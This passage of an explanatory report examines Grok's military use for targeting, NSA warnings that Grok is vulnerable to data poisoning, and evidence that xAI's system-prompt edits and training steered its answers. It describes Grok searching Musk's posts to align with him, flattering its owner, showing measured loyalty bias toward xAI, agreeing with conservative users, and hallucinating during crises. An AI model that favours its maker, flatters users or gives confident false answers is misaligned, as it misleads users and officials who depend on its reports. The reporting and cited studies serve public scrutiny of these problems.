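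If Grok contributed substantially to the first 2,000 strikes, investigators need to ask what it contributed to the strike on the school. If it had only just been deployed, the declaration filed in court exaggerated its importance. The Pentagon could settle much of this by disclosing which models Maven was running on 28 February and whether any of them processed information about the site.

#### How much weight the declaration can bear

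Stanley's statement is strong evidence that the military uses Grok for targeting in some way, because he made it under oath and is in a position to know what software the military runs. His assessment of Grok's value deserves more caution because the government was trying to end a lawsuit against Grok's maker. In a statement written for that purpose, he would naturally stress Grok's usefulness and have no reason to list its failures.

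The court was also unlikely to test the claims. The Justice Department argued that it had a right to dismiss the case and that its reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss". If the court accepted that argument, it would not need to decide whether Grok had made the strikes more efficient.

According to Air Force Times, Stanley's main concern was that closing the turbines would reduce xAI's capacity to train and improve future versions of Grok. His argument did not depend on the closure also shutting off the version soldiers were using. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice rejected his argument, calling the motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations like xAI" from environmental law. Earthjustice represents a party in the case and has an interest in the outcome, but the motion did protect a private company's power supply.

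### Warnings from the NSA and other officials

Several government agencies had raised concerns about Grok before the war, according to a late-February Wall Street Journal article quoted in Warren's letter of 15 March. They included the General Services Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and helps protect classified systems. The NSA conducted a classified review and "determined Grok had particular security concerns" that other models did not have.

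People who had reviewed Grok for government use told the newspaper that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated material in the data a model relies on. The risk is easy to see with Grok because its owner also runs a social network on which anyone can post. The chatbot in the ship incident mixed public information with secret intelligence in one answer, so if a hostile government planted false shipping records online, they might end up in a US intelligence report. There is no sign that this happened with the Chinese ship.

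The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI also circulated memos about Grok's safety. According to the Wall Street Journal, he stepped down partly because he felt that safety had become "an afterthought" in the rush to adopt AI. That complaint was about the department's whole approach to AI, including its use of Grok.

These warnings matter more than Grok's public scandals because they concern government use and compare Grok with its competitors. But the NSA's review is secret, and the public knows of it through unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were or whether xAI has fixed them. In the factual part of its June memorandum, the Justice Department described Grok as suitable for top-secret networks without mentioning the NSA's concerns. The Pentagon may have resolved them by then, or it may have decided that Grok was worth the risk.

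### Questions from Congress

Raskin and Garcia had each questioned the government about Grok before their joint letter. In July 2025 Raskin and other Jewish Democrats pressed the Pentagon about its new contract with xAI, days after the Hitler posts. That summer Garcia signed the House Oversight Democrats' letter asking the General Services Administration how it had tested Grok.

Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, went into much more detail in March 2026, sending Hegseth ten questions and requests with a deadline of 30 March. She requested copies of the agreement on classified systems and of the department's communications with Musk and xAI about it. She asked what would prevent Grok from leaking secrets, how the Pentagon was guarding against data poisoning, and what it had done about the warnings from the NSA, the General Services Administration and its own former official.

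Just over two weeks after the strike on the school, Warren asked whether the Pentagon planned to integrate Grok into critical operational systems and, if so, what would stop it from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions". If Stanley's account is accurate, the military was already using Grok for combat operations when she asked.

It is unclear whether Hegseth replied to Warren, or whether the two departments answered the House members' 2025 letters. Stanley publicly answered part of one question in his declaration, by confirming that Maven's users had Grok for targeting. The government volunteered the declaration to help xAI in court, eleven weeks after Warren's deadline. The memorandum's summary of the declaration does not mention the safeguards she asked about.

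### The Pentagon's case for using Grok

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for using language models in general. Intelligence agencies collect far more text than people can read, and an analyst who finds the relevant document an hour earlier may save lives. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from campaign planning to strikes. Schuler notes that the department's principles require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its personnel to exercise appropriate judgment.

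People made serious intelligence mistakes long before chatbots existed. Global Times reports that social media users responded to the ship story by recalling the false claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and the US bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. Some accused the military of blaming AI for its own poor analysis. These earlier mistakes support the Pentagon's case in one respect, because the fair comparison is between analysts with AI and analysts without it, and both will make mistakes.

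AI could also catch some of these errors. After the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compared every target with recent maps and satellite images might well detect that a building had become a school. It would need to use different sources from those used by the system it was checking, because two programs that rely on the same outdated record will probably make the same mistake.

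There is also a case for having several suppliers. The Justice Department's memorandum quotes a presidential directive of 5 June that criticizes earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Only three leading commercial models are suitable for the most secret networks, so losing one would matter. Stanley added that Grok Gov has features "found in no other frontier AI model", though the memorandum does not name those features.

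These arguments support using Grok less well than they support using AI in general. A second or third supplier protects the military against losing the first, but it doesn't have to be the one the NSA reportedly had particular concerns about. The safeguards are also less dependable than the principles suggest. CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. Human review stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, but only after aircraft were in the air.

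The Pentagon could best answer its critics with test results. Warren asked whether the department had put Grok through the evaluation it normally requires before buying a system. Comparing Grok Gov's error rate with those of the other approved models, on the tasks Maven's users give them, would be much more useful than a count of munitions.

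## Can Musk steer what Grok says?

In the House Democrats' letter, Raskin and Garcia write that there is "ample evidence" that designers can manipulate chatbots to serve their own agendas. xAI changed many of Grok's political answers in 2025, sometimes within days of a complaint from Musk. But nobody has shown that Musk or xAI steered the answer Trump received about Maduro.

### Where an owner can intervene

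Changing the training data is the slowest method, often taking months, and its effects are hard to target because a model learns from so many documents. Outsiders can see almost none of that data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found training data opaque across the industry. It scored xAI zero on basic information about its model, the same as Google and OpenAI.

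Musk's vow to rewrite human knowledge was a plan of this kind, and xAI has since produced something like it. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to compare 1,394 of its articles on members of governments with Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral. The paper found that Grokipedia particularly favored economically right-wing politicians and penalized socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia tended to favor. Grokipedia could influence chatbots even if no company trained a model on it, because AI systems already cite it. They had done so about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026).

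Post-training is faster and better suited to changing a model's general slant. Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that models have learned to follow instructions from as few as 1,000 sample answers. Someone must also write rules for scoring the model's answers, including rules that decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Outsiders seldom see these rules, though they can see the model's answers.

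xAI can also try out a new model without telling users. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* (2025) describes a two-week "silent rollout" in November 2025, during which the company compared Grok 4.1 with its predecessor on live conversations. The aim was apparently to measure quality, but a company could introduce a political change in the same way.

Developers can write instructions about a specific topic or person into Grok's system prompt. They can also block a source from live search or move another up the results. Users can often see the pages Grok cites, but not the ones the software left out. Timoneda adds that developers can filter questions before the model receives them or alter answers before users see them, and that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given result.

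| Point of control | Speed | How well it can be aimed | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Poorly; unrelated answers may change | Almost nothing |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Well for tone and general slant, less well for single facts | The answers, but not the cause |
| System prompt | Minutes | At a named topic or person, though it may spill over | The text, if xAI publishes it or Grok repeats it |
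| Live search | Almost immediately | At particular sources | Cited pages, but not omitted ones |

### Two instructions that xAI disowned

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder and the chief engineer of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports his explanation that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI, a rival company, and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

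xAI removed the instruction after users complained. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, tested Grok afterwards and found that it named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The instruction had not worked well even while it was active. In one archived conversation, Grok called Musk "a notable contender" for that title and also revealed that it had orders to ignore such sources.

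The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok had again stopped describing Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation when tested that April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. Different search results might also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

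On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in conversations about other subjects, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. A New York Times reporter first documented the replies, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern.

xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt which, according to the statement reproduced by IT-Online, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company already had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it. xAI did not identify the person responsible. It restored the old prompt, promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code. By 21 May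 Grok was answering questions on the subject from mainstream academic sources.

Both instructions suited Musk, since the first protected his reputation and the second promoted a story he had often spread himself. That is a reason for suspicion, but there is no public evidence that he ordered either one. The two cases are better evidence that Grok is easy to steer. If an employee could change its answers for everyone without approval, Musk, who controls the company, could presumably have the same done whenever he liked.

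The May instruction was also easy to catch because it affected answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed something was wrong when Grok answered a question about a dog by discussing South African farmers. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to detect.

### Answers that followed Musk without an instruction

In July 2025 users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Its reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza before answering "Israel".

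Others also found Grok consulting Musk's views. The data scientist Jeremy Howard recorded an answer on the conflict in which 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that it saw Grok consult Musk's latest posts when the chatbot was asked whether humans should colonize Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok also consulted his views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not on the best type of mango.

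Grok did not always do this. When another user asked about the conflict, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support".

Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. He thought there was a "good chance" that nobody had intended the behavior. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" that did not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

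This explanation fits the evidence well, but it also means that while the habit lasted, Musk could have changed some of Grok's answers just by posting on X. He would not have needed an engineer, and reviewing changes to the prompt would not have revealed this.

A second case followed in November 2025, when Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, said it would have picked him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 football draft, and called him the greatest person in modern history.

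Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting" into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Some users were probably competing to get the silliest answer, but Engadget pointed out that many of the questions looked straightforward and that the praise began within days of the Grok 4.1 update. xAI deleted many of the posts and replied to Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

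xAI reportedly wrote in the published prompt that Grok tended to mirror its creators' public remarks, called this "not the desired policy", and promised to fix the underlying model. If so, the tendency probably came from training, and a new prompt could only suppress it. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that xAI edited the prompt after the praise spread, to limit Grok's use of old posts by Musk and the company. But xAI's GitHub page lists the last update to the published prompts as 18 November, which seems too early to be a response to the praise.

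Musk is unlikely to have ordered answers that exposed him to ridicule. Those answers, like Grok's searches for his posts, suggest that Grok can favor its owner without being told to. A review of xAI's emails or instructions might therefore find no sign of wrongdoing even if Grok's answers favored him.

### What happened when Musk complained

The clearest sign of Musk's personal influence is a change in Grok's answer to one question. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favorite causes.

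Grok gave Musk's view just after he promised to change its answer, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, chatbots do vary their answers, and the edit that caused this one has not been found.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On 8 July, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. Three days later, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

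This is stronger evidence than a collection of screenshots because the reporters repeated their questions under different instructions. They also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which did not have xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So in mid-2025, much of Grok's slant came from a few lines of instructions.

The test also showed the limits of this method. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination, and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues moved further left. Forty-one questions are too few to conclude much from about any one subject, and the test measured political direction, not accuracy.

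### How Grok's politics compare with other chatbots'

A single score for political lean can mislead. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular questionnaire, and another in which models that leaned left on questionnaires voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Chatbots also adapt to the user, so an average can hide differences between the answers people get.

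Timoneda therefore tested six systems in 7,500 conversations, with scripted users who differed only in their political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two language models scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human ratings.

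On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not shift toward their views. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. It followed the same pattern when users then asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Grok also conceded the most to people who doubted climate change, while the other systems mostly kept their positions.

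Ordinary sycophancy can't fully explain this, since it would make a model agree with liberals too, as GPT did. Grok 3 had accommodated both sides on abortion. The newer Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives, although its average position stayed about the same. xAI may have chosen this, or it may be a side effect of another change in training or instructions.

The result is relevant to Trump, whom any model would recognize as a conservative user. It can't show how Grok would respond to a question about Venezuela, because a tendency measured on abortion and guns may not extend to foreign policy.

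### How Grok treats its own maker

The best evidence on owner bias comes from Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 question templates to ask 21 models, three from each company, about them. The questions included whether a story was accurate, whether it justified a boycott and how it reflected on the company's chief executive. They registered their main hypotheses and methods before running the test, which makes it harder to select a striking result afterwards.

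Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favorable to the company. Finke and Casper adjusted for the possibilities that the stories about xAI might have been worse than the others and that Grok might answer favorably about every company. Their equation treats each score as the sum of an overall average, separate adjustments for the model, story, judge and question template, a partiality term, and random error. The partiality term measures how much more favorable a company's models are when the story is about that company. It would be 1 if they were as favorable as possible to their maker and as unfavorable as possible to every other company, and 0 if they treated all companies alike.

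| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's figure is about four times OpenAI's. It amounts to roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, enough to soften an answer without making it obviously absurd. All three Grok models were among the four most partial of the 21. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.183, while Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1 each scored 0.130.

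A user asked Grok 4.3 how to change their dealings with xAI because of a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. Grok advised changing nothing and called the company's openness and speed "net positive signals". Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example. Of all the models, only two versions of Claude sometimes warned users that the discussion was about the model's own maker.

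The study cannot show why the models behave this way. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation, or caused the bias accidentally, for example by training on text written by its own employees. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency by itself. They accessed the models through a service for software developers, so Grok was probably running without the full instructions it gets on X. This suggests that the bias comes from training, though xAI also adds some hidden text to developers' requests. If the bias does come from training, reading the published prompts won't reveal it.

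### Evidence that Musk's control is limited

Grok often disagrees with Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok's political opinions have contradicted Musk's in many cases, including on immigration and transgender issues. In February 2025, Grok told Fortune that Musk "amplifies disinformation". That month it also told users that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty, a response Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". Grok was still criticizing Musk in November 2026, over his friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X.

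Attempts to steer Grok have also gone wrong in public. The February instruction didn't conceal what it was meant to hide, the May one spread into unrelated conversations, and Grok praised Hitler just after the July push against political correctness. These failures suggest that Musk lacks fine control over the chatbot.

These failures are good evidence that Grok does not simply repeat Musk's opinions, but weaker evidence against subtle influence, because the public tends to hear about the attempts that go wrong. Shifting Grok's answers slightly on a few subjects would cause no scandal, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of scored answers to measure a bias that no single conversation would reveal. The lack of a scandal does not show that anyone is steering Grok this way.

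### What xAI publishes

xAI has been more open about its instructions than most of its competitors. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclose none for their leading models. Some of the text is reassuring. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) allows the chatbot to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

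Publishing Grok's system prompts helps only if they match the ones in use. In July 2025, Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated its published prompts by hand, and called the process "clearly not adequate". By September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that same month. xAI had released several new models in between, including Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. It may have kept the same instructions throughout, but readers can't tell.

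The institute's list of published prompts covers the Grok website, X and the developer service, but not Grok Gov, the version officials are most likely to use at work.

xAI has also promised to work against sycophancy. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2026) describes its mission as "maximally truth-seeking" AI and says that it trains its models against deception and sycophancy. The framework's four main areas of risk are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The last could cover an owner who used a chatbot to mislead the public, but the description is about misuse of persuasive models in general.

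### Did anyone steer the answer about Maduro?

Musk can clearly steer Grok, since he controls xAI, the company that writes its instructions and trains it. After he complained about Grok's political answers, xAI moved them to the right, which is strong evidence that the company has used this power. The fertility answer suggests he could also get a single reply changed when it annoyed him.

The case that Musk steered Grok's answers to Trump is much weaker. Trump met Musk in December 2025, a few weeks after Grok had been praising Musk to anyone who asked, so the version Trump used may well have been biased toward its owner. But a tendency to flatter Musk would not necessarily affect a forecast about Venezuelans. No instruction about Venezuela or Maduro has surfaced, and an unbiased chatbot could easily have given the same answer.

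Researchers could test this the way the New York Times tested the earlier versions. If xAI still offers the model from that month, they could ask it about Maduro many times, with and without the prompt published on 18 November, and put the same question to other companies' chatbots. A large difference would be a reason to look further, but the test could not show what Trump typed, what the search tool returned that day, or what Musk said to him while they waited for the reply.

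## Is Grok less accurate than other chatbots?

Raskin and Garcia call the technology "demonstrably error-prone", but they give no error rate for Grok or any other chatbot. Results from independent tests are mixed. On a demanding test of factual knowledge, Grok was among the best models in November 2025, though its rivals were well ahead by late 2026. It did far worse at citing news articles, and it made serious mistakes about events that were still unfolding. The best-known simulations of foreign-policy decisions did not include Grok.

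### The versions of Grok

xAI replaces its models so quickly that a score can be out of date within weeks. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November, so Grok 4.1 was probably the version on offer to the public when Trump met Musk in December. In 2026 xAI released Grok 4.20 and 4.3 in the spring, 4.5 in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 on 21 September. According to Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, xAI had still not announced a release date for the next version by 6 December. Asked how it compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered, "Not as good."

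xAI's own tests of Grok 4.1 contain a warning for anyone who wanted to use it as an adviser. In the model card, a document in which a developer reports safety results, xAI gave Grok 4.1 a sycophancy rate of 19% or 23%, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. Grok 4's rate had been 7%. Companies design these tests differently, so the figures can't rank Grok against its rivals, but they suggest that the December version was more inclined to agree with its user than the one before it.

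### A test that penalizes guessing

The most useful independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the team then removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a particular type of coal coke to one decimal place.

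The models had no web access and were told to answer only if they were confident, since declining was better than being wrong. Another model, made by Google, graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis reports three results for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly:

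hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate ranges from zero, for a model that always admits when it doesn't know the answer, to 100%, for one that always gives a false answer instead. The third result, the index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

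Grok 4.7 gave about 15 false answers for every 100 questions. It answered 47% of the questions correctly, and its 29% hallucination rate applies only to the remaining 53%. Cross (2026) reports the 29% rate in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* but misreads it to mean that the model produces false information nearly one time in three.

### Grok's results in late 2025

When the test appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 tied OpenAI's GPT-5 for the highest accuracy, answering 39% of the questions correctly. It also guessed less often, with a hallucination rate of 64% against GPT-5's 81%. That works out to about 39 false answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

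Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly (36%), but it gave about 31 false answers and so had the highest index, 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked GPT-5.1 second and Grok 4 third, and no other model among the 36 tested scored above zero.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released that month, soon overtook Grok 4 on the index, scoring 13 and 10 against its 1. Gemini took the lead because it answered more questions correctly, even though Aigazine puts its hallucination rate at about 88%, well above Grok 4's.

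These results are for Grok 4, not the Grok 4.1 model that was probably public in December. They also don't mean that Grok was wrong most of the time in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that the best models often fail and turned off live search. A question about Maduro's unpopularity was much easier than one about coal coke. The test is still useful for comparing Grok with its rivals, and at the end of 2025 nothing in it suggested that Grok had unusually large gaps in its knowledge or was unusually prone to inventing facts.

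### Why a model that knows more can be a worse adviser

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is reliable, as Grok's development shows. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 35% in Grok 4.3 to 52% in Grok 4.5, a model three times as large, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%. The firm says this is common, because larger models contain more knowledge but are also more confident in it.

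If an official put the same 100 difficult questions to both versions, and each performed as it did in the test, Grok 4.3 would answer 35 correctly and give false answers to a quarter of the other 65, or about 16. It would decline or only partly answer the remaining 49, so the official would at least know to look elsewhere. Grok 4.5 would answer 52 correctly, give about 26 false answers, and decline or only partly answer 22. The official would get 17 more correct answers but also about ten more false ones, and the wording might not show which were false.

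Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses *k* points, Grok 4.3 scores 35 − 16*k* and Grok 4.5 scores 52 − 26*k*. The two scores are equal when *k* is 1.7, so the official should prefer Grok 4.5 if *k* is lower than that and Grok 4.3 if it is higher.

Grok 4.5 is clearly better than Grok 4.3 in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. But when an officer wants to know whether a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components, a false answer might do ten times as much harm as a correct one does good (*k* = 10). At that ratio, Grok 4.3 scores −125 and Grok 4.5 scores −208, so both would be worse than having no chatbot unless someone checked the answers before acting on them. On questions this hard, even Grok 4.3 does more harm than good once *k* reaches about 2.2.

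### Improvement and lost ground in 2026

xAI corrected much of this problem within three months. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 knew slightly less than Grok 4.5 but guessed considerably less often. Cross gives their accuracy and hallucination rates, from which the last two columns follow.

| Version | Tested | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions | Correct minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
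| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 | About 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | Spring 2026 | 35% | 25% | 16 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 52% | 54% | 26 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 48% | 34% | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 47% | 29% | 15 | 32 |

Grok 4.7 gives more correct answers than Grok 4.3 and slightly fewer false ones. It gives fewer than half as many false answers as Grok 4.

For a time in the spring, Grok had the lowest hallucination rate of any model. Artificial Analysis recorded 17% for an updated Grok 4.20. An earlier release had scored 22%, which The Decoder reported as a record, although Grok trailed the newest models from the major laboratories in overall performance. A model can get a low rate more easily if it often declines to answer, so the result doesn't prove that Grok 4.20 was the most useful source of facts, but it does show that Grok isn't always the chatbot most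 prone to hallucination.

By late 2026 the comparison was less favorable to Grok. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest index on the harder version, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Grok 4.7's score of about 32 comes from the older, easier version. Grok would probably score lower on the harder one, leaving it more than 20 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%.

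Broader tests show a similar decline in Grok's position. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 an overall score of 61 in August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Opus 5 at 63. The firm has since rebuilt its index around harder tasks, and its *Grok 4.6* now gives the model 31 points, compared with a median of 44 for comparable models. The drop from 61 mostly reflects the harder test, but the gap from the median shows that Grok 4.6 is no longer among the leading models. xAI has replaced it with Grok 4.7.

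Grok 4.7 still leads in some specialized work, according to *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), which xAI published under its newer name, SpaceXAI. The model completed 19.6% of tasks in a test of legal work, compared with 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross treats the 19.6% as a sign of unreliability, which is fair as advice to a law firm but misleading as a comparison, because both rivals scored lower. On clinical reasoning, Grok scored 56.7%, below Fable's 62.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.5%. xAI chose which rivals to include and left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had already tested.

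These general scores cannot replace a test of factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's overall intelligence does not reliably predict how often it hallucinates.

### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Many people use Grok by tagging it under a post on X to ask whether a claim is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that requests for information and verification were the most common prompts of this kind. It compared them with Community Notes, X's system for volunteers to add short corrections to posts they consider misleading. Of 69,157 posts where users consulted Grok, only 7,745, or about 11%, also had Community Notes activity.

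*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written no note for 84.4% of them, and only 968 displayed one. Grok answered 30,390 queries about the same posts, usually within about a minute. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, and only 55 posts showed a note before anyone asked.

Grok is therefore often the first check a reader sees, and frequently the only one. Its mistakes are more serious because volunteers seldom add a correction that could contradict it. Grok also rates posts as true, which volunteers rarely do, and the posts it rated true had received 50.7% of all likes in the sample. If Grok wrongly endorses a popular claim, its verdict may reach a very large audience with nothing beside it to raise doubts.

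Speed and coverage are useful when Grok is right. A correct answer after one minute can stop someone from sharing a false claim, while a better-researched note seven hours later will miss most of the people who saw the post. But these counts don't measure how often Grok's verdicts are correct, so they can't show whether it checks facts better or worse than the volunteers or another chatbot.

### News sources and breaking events

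Grok's worst result in a direct comparison comes from a test of how chatbots cite the news. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an extract from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. In 154 of its 200 answers, Grok 3 gave a link that led to an error page.

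This was an early release of Grok 3, tested about nine months before the Oval Office meeting, and later versions may do much better. The task was also narrow, since a chatbot can describe an event correctly and still attach a broken link. But a false citation is a serious fault for a government office, because a working link is the easiest way for an aide to check the chatbot's claims.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger study of chatbot answers about the news, but they didn't test Grok, so the results don't show how it compares today. They reported in October 2025 that 45% of more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had at least one significant problem.

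Chatbots have particular difficulty with events that are still unfolding. Their training data contains nothing about these events, and in the first hours live search may find more rumors than reporting. During the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab studied about 130,000 posts on X involving Grok. In replies posted within the same minute, Grok both confirmed and denied the damage shown in an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. It also variously placed the airport in Tehran, Beirut and Gaza.

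Grok also gave false answers about an attack in Sydney in the same month as Trump's session with it. On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach, and a bystander named Ahmed al Ahmed disarmed one of them. TechCrunch reported that Grok credited this to an "Edward Crabtree", whom a dubious news site seems to have invented. Grok also misidentified al Ahmed in a photograph as an Israeli hostage. It later corrected some of these answers.

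Both cases show that Grok can give confident and contradictory answers during a crisis. Neither includes other chatbots' answers to the same questions, so they don't establish that a rival would have done better. They are still more relevant to military decisions than a test about coal coke, because a president who asks about a crisis will often do so before reliable accounts exist.

### Tests of foreign-policy advice

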